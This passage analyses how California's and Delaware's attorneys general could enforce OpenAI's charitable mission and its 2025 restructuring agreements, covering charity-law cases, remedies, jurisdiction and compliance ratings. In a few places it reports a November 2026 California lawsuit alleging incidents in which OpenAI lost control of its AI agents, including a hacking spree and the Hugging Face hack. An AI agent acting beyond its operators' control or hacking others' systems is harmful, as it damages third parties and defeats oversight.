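Delaware's rules come mostly from court decisions, including one about a charity that, like the foundation, controlled a large technology business. Howard Hughes was the only trustee of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which owned the defense contractor Hughes Aircraft. After he died in 1976 without a clear successor, Delaware's attorney general asked the Court of Chancery to settle who controlled the institute. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), the court accepted that the attorney general could sue over a charitable corporation as well as a charitable trust. It appointed new trustees in 1984, and they sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors a year later for about $5 billion.

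The attorney general had no authority over how Hughes Aircraft did business, but the case still changed who owned it. That is an encouraging precedent for anyone hoping to influence OpenAI's company through the foundation. However, the Hughes case took years, even though the institute owned all of its company and had no one on its board. The foundation owns only part of OpenAI's company, and it has eleven directors who would fight to keep their seats.

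The standard of conduct comes from *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation. The Delaware Supreme Court judged the charity's directors by the rules for business corporations, which are looser than those for trustees, and said that courts should not second-guess a charity's decisions merely because they doubt the decisions are wise. It also held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Not For Private Gain (2025) relied on this passage in its April open letter to both attorneys general. According to the letter, an act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals exceeds the corporation's powers, even if disinterested directors approve it.

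A Delaware judge would probably defer to the Safety and Security Committee if it approved a model after studying mixed evidence. But if the board gave up the foundation's Class N stock to please investors, an attorney general could argue that it had discarded the foundation's main means of pursuing the mission. That is much closer to the kind of threat described in *Oberly*.

Nine of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which could lead courts to defer to them less. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who serve on two boards owe full loyalty to both. If the foundation and the company had conflicting interests, such as over the price of shares, an attorney general could ask the shared directors to prove that their decision was fair to the foundation. The directors have a stronger defense on safety issues, because both roles now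 require them to consider only the mission. On those issues, a judge would have more reason to be suspicious of their investments in OpenAI's suppliers than of their second board seat.

### California's statute

Most of California's rules are in a statute that starts at section 12580 of the Government Code. Section 12598 gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting the assets of charities. California's courts treat a charity's property as a charitable trust even if no donor attached a condition to a gift, so whoever holds the property must use it for the charity's declared purpose.

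This makes a charity's history more important. OpenAI's first certificate of incorporation, in 2015, said that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", but OpenAI later dropped those words. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked California to intervene. Their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argued that OpenAI could not use assets gathered under the old purpose, or products developed with them, for the new one. A Delaware court would be more likely to start with the current certificate. The California argument has a practical weakness, because a judge who enforced the old wording strictly might make OpenAI publish models that would be safer kept private. The petitioners conceded that open-source AI raises concerns.

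In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the case that allowed a minority of trustees to sue, the California Supreme Court described the attorney general as the public's representative in overseeing charities. It also said the public needs other enforcers, because an attorney general may never learn of the misconduct or may be too busy to sue unless the harm to the public is serious. Both problems are worse when the charity controls a company whose work few lawyers understand.

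### From investigation to lawsuit

The attorney general can open an investigation in response to a complaint or a newspaper story, and does not need a judge's permission. Section 12588 of California's Government Code lets the office examine whether a charity is carrying out its purposes. The office can order people to testify under oath and hand over documents, but must give them 14 days' notice. The order has the force of a subpoena, so a court can punish anyone who ignores it.

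The statute extends this power to any "corporation, or other person", even outside the charity. California's attorney general could therefore question the company's engineers about a model to find out whether the foundation had properly supervised its release. The office has more power to investigate the company than to give it orders. Delaware has no comparable charity statute, so its attorney general relies on the common law and general investigative powers.

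People can still resist state investigations. In a separate lawsuit in November 2026, California accused OpenAI of stonewalling them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is true, the attorney general's office may have to spend months in court before it sees the evidence it needs for a charity case.

Many investigations end in a settlement, as both reviews of OpenAI's restructuring did. If talks fail, the attorney general can sue the foundation, its directors or both, in California's Superior Court or Delaware's Court of Chancery. The complaint must identify something that the foundation's board or its committee did wrong. For example, if the committee approved a model to avoid disrupting a share sale, even though its advisers had called the model unsafe, the state would allege that the committee's members had put the company's finances ahead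 of the foundation's purpose. The state would try to prove this with minutes, emails and testimony, and would not have to show that the model had harmed anyone.

Both offices have already taken the position that OpenAI's mission covers today's products, though the directors might reply that the mission concerns AGI and that the model falls short of it. After deaths linked to ChatGPT, Bonta wrote to OpenAI that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that "our respective offices" would enforce it, Wilkins reports in *OpenAI Execs Are Extremely Upset*. The letter does not bind a court, but it would make it awkward for either state to argue later that the mission excludes those products.

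California allows ten years to bring a case of this kind. The long deadline matters because directors' emails often become public only years later, through someone else's lawsuit. Section 12598 entitles the attorney general to recover legal fees and expert costs from the defendants.

### What a court could order

The easiest order to obtain would be an injunction forbidding the foundation from giving up its Class N stock, or consenting to a change in the company's public benefit, until the case was over. An order for the foundation to halt a particular model would be harder to obtain, because the judge would be making the technical decision that the law leaves to the committee. A judge would be more likely to order the committee to see the missing test results and vote again.

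Courts can also make directors repay losses they cause a charity. This works well against people who enriched themselves, and could apply if the foundation sold shares too cheaply to insiders. Recklessness is harder to address this way, because rushing out a dangerous model might raise the value of the foundation's stake and leave no loss to repay. Delaware also lets a corporation's certificate of incorporation protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty.

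Removing the foundation's directors would affect the company most. A new foundation board could replace the company's directors by its own vote, so the judge would not have to order the company to do anything. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain asked both states to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring. Neither state is known to have sought anyone's removal. Judges are reluctant to remove directors who have not committed serious misconduct, and they would have to remove enough of the eleven directors to change the majority.

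A court can instead give a charity's property to someone else. When the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society tried to distribute its property among its own members in the 1950s, California's courts transferred it to a historical society as the new trustee. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* sought a similar transfer of OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits. Public Citizen (2024) had already asked Bonta to consider dissolving the nonprofit and using its wealth to endow foundations for AI ethics and safety. Public Citizen's model was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer whose conversion to a for-profit business produced more than $3.2 billion for health foundations.

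OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its reply to the coalition, rejected the comparison. It argued that the health care cases depended on statutes written for health care, and that OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting to anything. It also said that the nonprofit had diverted nothing, because it had received fair value, based on an independent valuation, for the assets it transferred to the business in 2019. If that valuation was sound, this is a good answer to a claim about lost money, but not to a claim that the directors neglected the mission.

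Dissolution would make even less sense now than in 2024. The foundation's special shares are the main legal connection between the company and the mission, so a court would have to find another charity to hold them before closing the foundation. The California provisions that Public Citizen cited are also written for nonprofits formed in California. Delaware's attorney general could ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the foundation's charter under section 284 of the state's corporation law, but another charity would still have to hold the shares.

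Enforcing charity law in court would be slow. New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association over its leaders' spending in August 2020, and the jury reached a verdict in February 2024. By then a judge had dismissed the request to dissolve the organization. The jury ordered the NRA's former chief to repay more than $4 million, and the judge later barred him from holding office there for ten years. An AI company can release several generations of models in that time, so a temporary injunction might matter more than the final judgment in a dispute about a particular model.

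### The limit of acting through the foundation

A second letter from Not For Private Gain (2025), sent that May, explains why control of the foundation may not be enough. Under the old structure, the nonprofit managed the business through an entity it wholly owned, and the operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. The attorneys general could make the nonprofit's board honor its purpose, and the board could make the business do so. A court order could therefore have reached any decision the business made.

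A stockholder has less power than a manager. It can elect and remove directors, but the directors run the company according to their own legal duties. Not For Private Gain quotes the Delaware Supreme Court as saying that stockholders' control is "often latent and indirect in form". Charity law only lets the attorneys general make the foundation do what it already could, so if the foundation lacks the power to correct a decision, they lack it too. Michael Dorff, a law professor, and Tyler Whitmer, an organizer of the campaign, warned in Tech Policy Press that the states might be "commanding a body that lacks the power to execute their judgment".

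Replacing the directors does not fully solve this, because the new directors would have the same balancing duty in ordinary business decisions. Even if a court found that the foundation should have stopped the company from using private conversations to sell advertising, the new directors might conclude that their duty required them to continue the practice. *Not For Private Gain* points out that they could conclude this even if they expected to be removed for it.

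The letter proposed that the company's certificate make the mission the directors' primary duty. It also asked the states to choose between two ways of enforcing that duty. One would give the nonprofit at least the powers it had under the old operating agreement, including the power to fire executives. The other would create a separate enforcement system, as independent and robust as the attorneys general.

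OpenAI gave its fullest answer on control in its letter responding to the coalition, also written in May 2025. It stressed the nonprofit's vetoes and its powers over the company's board. These let the nonprofit decide who runs the company, but they do not solve the problem of the directors' duties. The letter acknowledged that the directors must balance the mission against other interests.

Five months later, the final deal solved part of the problem. The safety clause bars replacement directors from citing investors' interests to justify repeating a dangerous decision, and the foundation's committee can halt a release itself. An attorney general who wanted to stop a dangerous model could therefore make a useful demand of the foundation. The May letter's argument still holds for advertising, prices and lobbying. The foundation also never received the power to fire executives, which the letter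 had called for.

*Not For Private Gain* slightly overstates its case when it says that attorneys general have no direct authority over the company's choice of profit over purpose, short of criminal activity. Section 284 applies to business corporations as well as charities, so Delaware could in theory ask a court to revoke the company's charter for abusing its powers, though that threat is too drastic to be very credible. Ordinary laws are more useful. In November 2026, for example, California sued the company for allegedly creating a public nuisance and making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). But these laws don't require the company to pursue its mission, and it could break them even while sincerely pursuing it.

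### Can California police a Delaware nonprofit?

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation usually governs disputes between a corporation and its directors. This prevents a company with offices in twenty states from having twenty sets of rules for its board. The foundation could use the doctrine to argue that only Delaware law should govern its directors, and perhaps that only Delaware's attorney general should oversee them.

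The *Petition for Attorney General Action* accepted that Delaware law covers matters like bylaws and meetings. It argued that charitable property is different, because OpenAI has always had its headquarters in California and built up its assets there. It cited *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), in which a California appeals court recognized an exception to using the law of the state of incorporation when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. The case helps the petition's argument, but its facts were quite different. A chief executive claimed that a Delaware company based in California had fired him for reporting possible wrongdoing, and the court applied California law because the state has a strong interest in protecting whistleblowers.

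In a footnote to its response, OpenAI declined to argue the issue, saying that questions about the scope of California's authority and the choice between the two states' laws were "not profitably addressed" while it was cooperating with both offices. This was sensible because OpenAI was seeking Bonta's approval, and telling him that he lacked jurisdiction would not have helped. OpenAI did not concede the point, so the foundation's lawyers could still raise the objection in a later case. But OpenAI also agreed to settle disputes under the 2025 deal in a San Francisco court, which makes it harder to object to a case about the promises in the deal, though not necessarily to one making wider claims about the directors' duties.

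California has a good answer to at least part of the objection in section 12582.1, which defines a charitable corporation to include similar organizations from other states that do business or hold property in California for charitable purposes. The foundation does both, so it would struggle to avoid an investigation or a lawsuit over its assets. It would have a better chance of persuading a judge to use Delaware's more lenient standard to decide whether its directors had done anything wrong.

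The answer also depends on which order California seeks. Freezing a sale of shares concerns charitable property, while removing a director is central to a corporation's internal affairs. California's authority is therefore weakest over removing directors, the remedy that would change the company most. Delaware's courts would probably resist such an order, since their supreme court held in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005) that California could not impose its own voting rules on a Delaware company's stockholders. If the two attorneys general agreed, Delaware's could seek the removal while California's protected the assets. If they disagreed, the foundation could cite one attorney general's view against the other's.

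### What each office stands to gain or lose

Delaware's review of the restructuring took more than a year, and the state hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. This shows that a small office can hire outside experts for a single large transaction. Continuously supervising an AI company is harder, because somebody has to notice a questionable decision and understand why it matters. California's charity lawyers also have more than 100,000 other registered organizations to watch, while Delaware does not keep a general register of charities.

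OpenAI also had more reason to cooperate in 2025, when it needed both states not to oppose a deal that its investors were demanding. It would get nothing in return for cooperating with an investigation today. The planned stock market listing could restore some of the states' bargaining power, because investors would worry about a pending lawsuit over who controls the company. An attorney general who waits until after the listing will have less bargaining power and will risk upsetting many more stockholders.

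The two officials who approved the restructuring will also decide whether to enforce it. The Associated Press called the November 2026 race for Bonta when early returns showed him leading his Republican opponent, Michael Gates, by 63.6% to 36.4% (Daily Bruin, *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general*, 2026). Jennings had beaten two Democratic challengers in the September primary (Curtis, *Kathy Jennings to remain as AG following Tuesday's primary*, 2026), and Democrats then kept every statewide office in Delaware (Byrne, *Delaware Democrats deliver big wins in statewide races*, 2026).

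Having approved the arrangement gives both offices an advantage in enforcing it, because they know the documents and what OpenAI said in private to win their approval. But if Bonta and Jennings sued on the grounds that the foundation cannot restrain the company, voters might ask why they had accepted the arrangement. They would find it easier to sue if OpenAI had misled them, since they could then blame OpenAI instead of their own judgment.

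EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of California civic groups, offered Bonta roughly this way out in May 2026. One member said evidence from the Musk trial increasingly suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts while seeking his approval. The coalition asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the listing and a review of whether the foundation's governance prevents conflicts of interest. Bonta, a Democrat, has some reason to listen because the coalition includes labor unions and philanthropic groups. Term limits prevent him from running for attorney general again, but he could seek another office in which their support would matter.

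Earlier petitions had some success. In May 2025, OpenAI abandoned its plan to remove the nonprofit's control, within weeks of the coalition's petition and the first letter from Not For Private Gain. The letter's signatories included several former OpenAI employees and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks. Jennings and Bonta had also pressed OpenAI to change its plan, so it is hard to separate the petitioners' influence from theirs. The petitioners had much less success with their more ambitious demands, such as moving the assets to independent charities or keeping the caps on investors' profits.

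OpenAI has some influence of its own, because California benefits from the jobs and tax revenue it brings. Wilkins describes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives discussed leaving the state if Bonta blocked the restructuring. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that it would keep working constructively with both offices. Moving would have been expensive, many of its researchers might have stayed behind, and California would have kept its claim to assets that the nonprofit had already built up there. When Bonta announced the deal in October 2025, he listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among its benefits. The threat may therefore have had some effect, but Bonta still took the company to court less than two weeks after his reelection.

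Delaware would lose less than California if OpenAI left, but a reputation for hostility to business would hurt it more. Taxes and fees from corporations provide roughly a quarter of the state's revenue, and Musk moved Tesla's incorporation to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down his pay package. A dramatic intervention at OpenAI could worry other companies, but few of them are controlled by charities, and Jennings could fairly say that a case about a charity's special duties has little to do with them. Investors also come to Delaware because its courts enforce corporate documents, so an attorney general who ignored OpenAI's documents could hurt the state's reputation too.

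### Why California declined to join Musk's lawsuit

Before OpenAI completed its restructuring, Musk asked Bonta's office for relator status, which would have let him sue in California's name to enforce OpenAI's mission. The office refused in April 2025. According to press reports at the time, its lawyers did not see how Musk's case would serve the public interest, and noted that he was seeking control of OpenAI's assets himself. A group of investors led by Musk had offered $97.4 billion for those assets that February. According to the part of its letter that OpenAI quotes, the office also said that the Internal Revenue Service should decide whether OpenAI had violated its tax-exempt status.

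Musk owned a competing AI company, so he would have profited if the lawsuit had weakened OpenAI. His stated aim of preserving the nonprofit's control overlapped with the public's interest, but an attorney general who let him sue in the state's name would have been responsible for his tactics and for any settlement he made. Bonta was also negotiating with OpenAI at the time, which would have been hard to do well if Musk had been suing it on California's behalf.

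The refusal is therefore weak evidence of whether Bonta thought the allegations were true. Jennings did not side with Musk either. In December 2024, she filed a friend-of-the-court brief in his case that explained her authority over the nonprofit and her review of its plans. Both officials preferred to negotiate with OpenAI themselves, and the promises they obtained gave them something more specific to enforce than a charity's general duty to its mission.

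## The 2025 agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI made its promises to California in an agreement of 28 numbered paragraphs (California Attorney General, 2025). Many of the paragraphs describe the structure OpenAI was about to adopt, including the Class N stock and the safety clause. Fewer give the state a basis for acting once that structure is in place.

### What California can ask for

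Members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must work with the office on an agenda and give it timely information about OpenAI's operations and progress toward the mission. By November 2026, California should have had four chances to question the company's executives, but Not For Private Gain found nothing public about how often the meetings happen or what they cover. The clause gives the state no right to see minutes or attend board meetings. An executive can probably avoid discussing a failed safety test unless the state already knows to ask about it.

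The foundation must also promptly send California the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right, along with any material amendments. The state's lawyers should therefore know more than the public about which decisions need the committee's approval. But they have no similar right to receive the support and services agreement, which determines whether the foundation gets the staff it needs.

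The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control of the company, a change to the mission in the company's certificate of incorporation, an amendment that materially weakens the Class N stock, or a move of either organization's headquarters out of California. The attorney general may hire experts to review these proposals, and the foundation must pay the reasonable cost. The foundation does not have to pay for experts on other matters, so the state would probably have to pay for a computer scientist to examine whether the committee approved a dangerous model.

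The agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both sides consent in writing, so a stock market listing would leave it in force. However, a future attorney general and the foundation could agree to end it without asking a judge or telling the public.

Disputes under the agreement go to San Francisco Superior Court, but the attorney general "reserves all rights and waives none", so he can still bring other kinds of cases. In November 2026, Bonta filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in the same court, naming both the foundation and the company as defendants. Its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not the agreement or charity law.

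The complaint also suggests that neither the promised quarterly meetings nor subpoenas had given Bonta's office the information it needed. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details about incidents in which the company lost control of its AI agents, and of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

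### Does the agreement bind the company?

The agreement names only the attorney general and OpenAI, Inc. as parties, and a later paragraph limits its terms to the parties, although its definition of "OpenAI" as OpenAI, Inc. "together with its subsidiaries" might seem to include the company. The company could hardly have signed as a public benefit corporation, because it filed its certificate of incorporation on 28 October 2025, a day after the agreement's date. Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel at an operating subsidiary called OpenAI OpCo, LLC, signed for OpenAI, Inc.

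California could argue that the company adopted the agreement later. A new corporation can take on a contract that its founders made before it existed, and courts sometimes infer that it has done so when it knowingly accepts the contract's benefits. The company got the restructuring it wanted, and it publishes the OpenAI Charter as the agreement requires. The argument is plausible, but the paragraph limiting the terms to the named parties counts against it.

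A claim against the foundation would be simpler, because a party to a contract can promise that someone else will do something and is responsible if they don't. The foundation agreed that the company would publish annual reports, so the foundation would be in breach if the company failed to publish one. Because it appoints the company's entire board, the foundation could not easily claim that it was powerless to prevent the failure.

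A court would probably treat OpenAI's commitments as promises made in exchange for California's agreement not to object. The list of commitments begins with "It is therefore agreed", and much of it concerns what OpenAI will do for years to come. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) also describes the terms as concessions that Bonta secured. OpenAI might argue that the commitments are not promises, because the agreement calls them "Representations", a word lawyers often use for statements of fact that the other side relies on. If that is all they are, California's main remedy would be to take back its decision not to object.

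### What a court could order

The agreement sets no fine for breaking it. By contrast, Not For Private Gain notes that California's AI safety law, SB 53, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework.

California could have asked OpenAI to accept the same terms in a stipulated judgment, a settlement that becomes a court order when a judge signs it. OpenAI would then have risked contempt of court as soon as it broke a promise. Under the agreement, the state must first sue, prove the breach and win an order, and OpenAI would be in contempt only if it disobeyed that order.

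Damages would help little, because the state could rarely show that a late report or a missing director had cost it money. It would instead ask for specific performance, a court order to carry out the promise. Section 3390 of California's Civil Code forbids such an order when the promise was to get a third person to act. The foundation could cite this rule if California asked the court to make it deliver the company's annual report. To avoid this problem, the state could ask the court to make the foundation use its own powers, for example by demanding the report from the company's directors and considering whether to replace them if they refused.

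The same section rules out specific performance when the terms are too vague to identify exactly what must happen. That would probably defeat a claim that OpenAI had done too little to "mitigate risks to teens", because the agreement does not specify any measures. Each board's duties under Delaware law also limit the promise to keep both headquarters in California. A court could much more easily enforce the requirements to give notice, deliver the committee's contract and appoint a director by a deadline.

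California would have a stronger claim if OpenAI had misled it. The state agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had disclosed every fact material to the review. If OpenAI left one out, as EyesOnOpenAI suspects, Bonta could object. But a judge would be reluctant to unwind the restructuring after new investors had put in $122 billion, so the threat of an objection would be more useful for negotiating better terms.

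Outsiders almost certainly cannot enforce the agreement. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), residents of East Los Angeles sued several companies that had taken federal money in return for promising jobs to unemployed people there but had not provided all the jobs. The California Supreme Court held that the residents had no claim because the government had not intended its contracts to give them a right to sue. OpenAI's intended beneficiaries are a far larger and less defined group, which weakens their case, as does the agreement's limit to the named parties.

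### Contract, condition or declaration in Delaware

Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection rather than a memorandum of understanding. The statement formally declares that her office would not oppose the restructuring, and the Delaware Department of Justice described OpenAI's commitments as a condition of issuing it.

The Delaware statement and the California agreement have much the same content. Not For Private Gain matches 19 numbered paragraphs of the statement to paragraphs in the agreement, including those on meetings, notice, experts and annual reports. It lists no Delaware counterpart to the promises about keeping the headquarters and charitable assets in California.

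Delaware politicians described the outcome in words that suggest a contract, but those words don't determine its legal effect. On the day of the announcement, the Delaware Office of the Governor called it a settlement in *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025). The Office of Senator Chris Coons called it an agreement in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025).

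The Delaware statement is best understood as a declaration conditional on OpenAI making the commitments. It does not seem to have required OpenAI to finish carrying them out, because one commitment gave the company a year to have a second director who served only on the foundation's board. A later breach would therefore not automatically cancel the statement. Jennings could withdraw it, but that would not reverse the transaction, which closed in October 2025.

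Delaware's attorney general could also argue that she and OpenAI formed a contract, because OpenAI made commitments in return for her decision not to object. A contract does not have to be labeled as one, and the two sides do not always have to sign the same page. But this argument is harder to make in Delaware than in California, where the document's text calls it an agreement and names a court for disputes.

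Jennings needs a contract less than Bonta does, because she can sue the foundation's directors in Delaware's Court of Chancery without the dispute over jurisdiction that California might face. In such a suit, the commitments would be good evidence of what the directors knew the mission required. Not For Private Gain reports that Jennings told the Financial Times her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

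### A proposal to change the mission

If OpenAI were preparing to list its shares, its bankers might want a purpose that investors would find easier to understand. The company's board could then propose amending Article III of its certificate of incorporation to change the mission to building AGI that is useful to customers. The amendment would need the foundation's written approval as well as the stockholder vote that Delaware law generally requires. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would already have seen the proposal.

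Before consenting, the foundation must send California a notice with all the material facts. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so the 21 days do not begin. If the foundation sends only a two-page summary, for example, the state can reply that it also needs the bankers' advice and the board papers. This is the closest California comes to a power to delay. But the agreement does not specify who decides whether a notice is complete, so the foundation could insist that its notice was complete and start counting the 21 days.

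During the three weeks, California could question the foundation's directors and hire experts at the foundation's expense. Delaware would also receive notice. Three weeks is only one day longer than the notice California law requires when a California charity sells substantially all its assets. The sale of a nonprofit hospital generally needs the attorney general's written consent, but the agreement gives Bonta no such power over OpenAI's mission. The agreement makes the foundation pay the state's costs of "making the determination" but doesn't define what Bonta would determine.

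If California has done nothing by day 21, the foundation can consent. A letter of objection would embarrass the directors but not stop them. To stop them, the state would have to ask a judge for a temporary restraining order before they consented.

California could argue that the amendment would break OpenAI's promise that the company's mission "will be identical" to the foundation's. OpenAI would answer that the agreement requires notice of a change to the company's mission, which would be pointless if every change were forbidden. That is a fair point, so California would do better to rely on charity law. Removing the mission from the company would be hard to reconcile with the foundation directors' duty to advance it. A judge would probably freeze the amendment until the case ended, because restoring the old mission would be much harder once people had bought shares under the new one.

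The foundation could also change its own mission first. The notice clause covers only the mission in the company's certificate, and the promise to preserve the foundation's mission applies "as of the Recapitalization". OpenAI could argue that the promise applied only at closing and that the foundation is free to change its mission later. California would still have a charity law claim over assets the foundation had built up under the old purpose.

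The company could more easily leave Article III alone and interpret it differently. OpenAI described its mission in nine annual tax filings and changed the wording six times, finally removing every reference to safety, according to Fortune (2026). Neither rewording a tax filing nor publishing a policy paper triggers the notice clause. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) repeated the mission but said that five core principles, beginning with "democratization", guide its work, whereas the agreement describes the Charter as the source of the company's principles. OpenAI still publishes the Charter, and the newer principles may be compatible with it. But if the company gradually stopped using the Charter, it would not have to give California 21 days' notice.

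### Compliance after one year

The most detailed public reviews of OpenAI's compliance come from campaigners. Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology wrote the September 2026 review for the Not For Private Gain campaign with Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode AI. The campaign had opposed the restructuring, but its ratings are fairly cautious, and it found no definite breach of any of the 20 commitments it examined.

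| Not For Private Gain's rating | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; foundation's control; identical missions; publishing the Charter; committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets in California; foundation's vetoes; committee's role and contract; its chair's access; meetings with the states; 21 days' notice; training for shared directors |
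| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Safety clause; staff and resources for the foundation; independent majority on the company's board |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict of interest policies and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | Second director serving only on the foundation's board; annual mission report |

"Presumed compliant" mostly means the campaigners saw no sign of a breach, and they often had no way to check. For example, OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that the committee's contract is still in place. Christiano's appointment to the foundation's board later that month settled one of the two open items.

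The rating for staff and resources also shows how the agreement can fail without anyone breaking it. The company only has to supply what the foundation reasonably requires. If the foundation lacks the staff to oversee the company but its board never asked for analysts, the company may have done nothing wrong. The state would then have to argue that the foundation's directors neglected their duties, which is harder to prove than a breach of the agreement.

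The rating for the safety clause depends on incidents at the company, above all the Hugging Face hack. These incidents are good reasons to investigate, but they do not prove that directors considered stockholders' interests. Not For Private Gain also found that the company's Preparedness Framework, its main policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. That omission is not obviously a breach either, though the power was the most important safeguard the states had obtained. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would update the framework.

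In October 2026, campaigners who had written to Bonta that May published a harsher assessment, *OpenAI Report Card*. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also criticizes OpenAI for removing safety from its mission and dissolving four safety teams.

These are reasonable criticisms of OpenAI's priorities, but they would make weak claims under the agreement. Fortune found the changed wording in tax filings, but the agreement covers the mission in the certificates of incorporation. Not For Private Gain found no public change to that mission since the restructuring. Two of the four teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024, before the agreement existed, and OpenAI did not promise to keep any particular team. The report card also claims that the agreement requires the foundation to staff its committee properly. No paragraph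 expressly requires this, though such a promise would have been useful.

### The annual mission report

The company must publish "fully public reports at least annually" that demonstrate its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain found no such report in September 2026, and the company appears not to have published one by early December, more than thirteen months after the restructuring closed.

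If the year is counted from the closing date, the first report was due by 28 October 2026. But the agreement sets no date, and OpenAI could say that it intends to cover a full financial year and publish some months later, as companies usually do with annual reports. That would be a fairly good excuse for publishing in early 2027, but a poor one for publishing much later. OpenAI does not appear to have explained the delay publicly.

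The agreement requires the company to report on its own progress, and the foundation's announcements are not a substitute for that reporting. For example, OpenAI's March 2026 update on the foundation's grant plans is useful for judging the foundation as a grantmaker, but it does not meet this requirement.

Delaware law requires public benefit corporations to report to their stockholders only every two years and does not make them publish the report, so OpenAI's promise to the states adds to the legal minimum. But the promise lets the company decide almost all of the report's content. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain how OpenAI interprets "safety and security", when the committee has delayed models, what staff the committee has, what it learned about safety incidents, and how shared directors handle their conflicting duties. OpenAI could omit all of these topics and still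 argue that it had kept its promise.

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives some idea of what OpenAI might publish. Anthropic, a competitor that is also a public benefit corporation, assesses itself under five headings, which range from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits. It cites, for example, the use of its AI model to speed up reports on an Ebola outbreak. The report ends with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern Anthropic. OpenAI could ask its Safety and Security Committee to write similar comments. An account of the committee's disagreements with the company would be more useful to the states than a list of ChatGPT's beneficial uses.

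*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) argues that leading AI companies ultimately put their financial interests ahead of their missions when the two conflict. OpenAI's report could help test that claim if it described such a conflict and what the directors did about it. Until the company publishes a report, Bonta can ask about these decisions at the quarterly meetings, but the public will not hear the answers.

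## Minority stockholders under Delaware's public benefit corporation law

Under Delaware law, only stockholders with large holdings, such as Microsoft and SoftBank, can sue the company's directors for breaching the balancing duty. They can do so without help from an attorney general or the foundation. The duty covers ordinary business decisions such as advertising, pricing and lobbying, where charity law is weakest. But these investors have paid billions of dollars for a share of the company's profits, and most have little reason to sue over a neglected mission.

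### What the directors owe, and to whom

Under section 365(b) of the corporation law, people whom the company materially affects cannot sue over how the directors balance competing interests, and neither can people with an interest in the mission. If one of the company's data centers drained a town's wells, the directors would have to weigh the town's interests against profit and the mission. If they ignored the town, it could sue the company under environmental or nuisance law, but only the company or its stockholders could sue over the directors' failure to weigh the town's interests.

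Stockholders who do sue must overcome the safe harbor in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, which protects directors' informed, disinterested decisions. For example, if the board read a serious study of the effect on users before deciding to show advertisements beside medical questions in ChatGPT, a stockholder would almost certainly lose, even if the judge thought the decision harmful. The stockholder would have a better chance if the directors had seen only revenue forecasts, because they would have known little about two of the three interests they had to weigh.

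Under section 365(c), owning stock in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. A director with a billion dollars of OpenAI shares can therefore vote to favor profit and keep the safe harbor's protection. But the exemption covers only stock in the company itself, so some directors could still lose that protection because they hold stakes in OpenAI's suppliers.

Even a stockholder who won would probably not recover any money. A large company's certificate usually spares directors from damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. Under section 365(c), a director's failure to balance the required interests counts as neither for this purpose if the director has no conflict of interest and the certificate doesn't provide otherwise. A court could still order the board to reverse or reconsider its decision.

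### The first ruling on these duties

Delaware had allowed public benefit corporations for thirteen years before one of its courts ruled on their directors' duties. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), the Court of Chancery in July 2026 dismissed a suit by investors in MPower Financing, which lends to international students. MPower had run short of cash early in 2025. Two funds that had already lent it nearly $109 million offered $20 million more, on terms that let them convert their loans into stock. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 when MPower last raised money in 2021.

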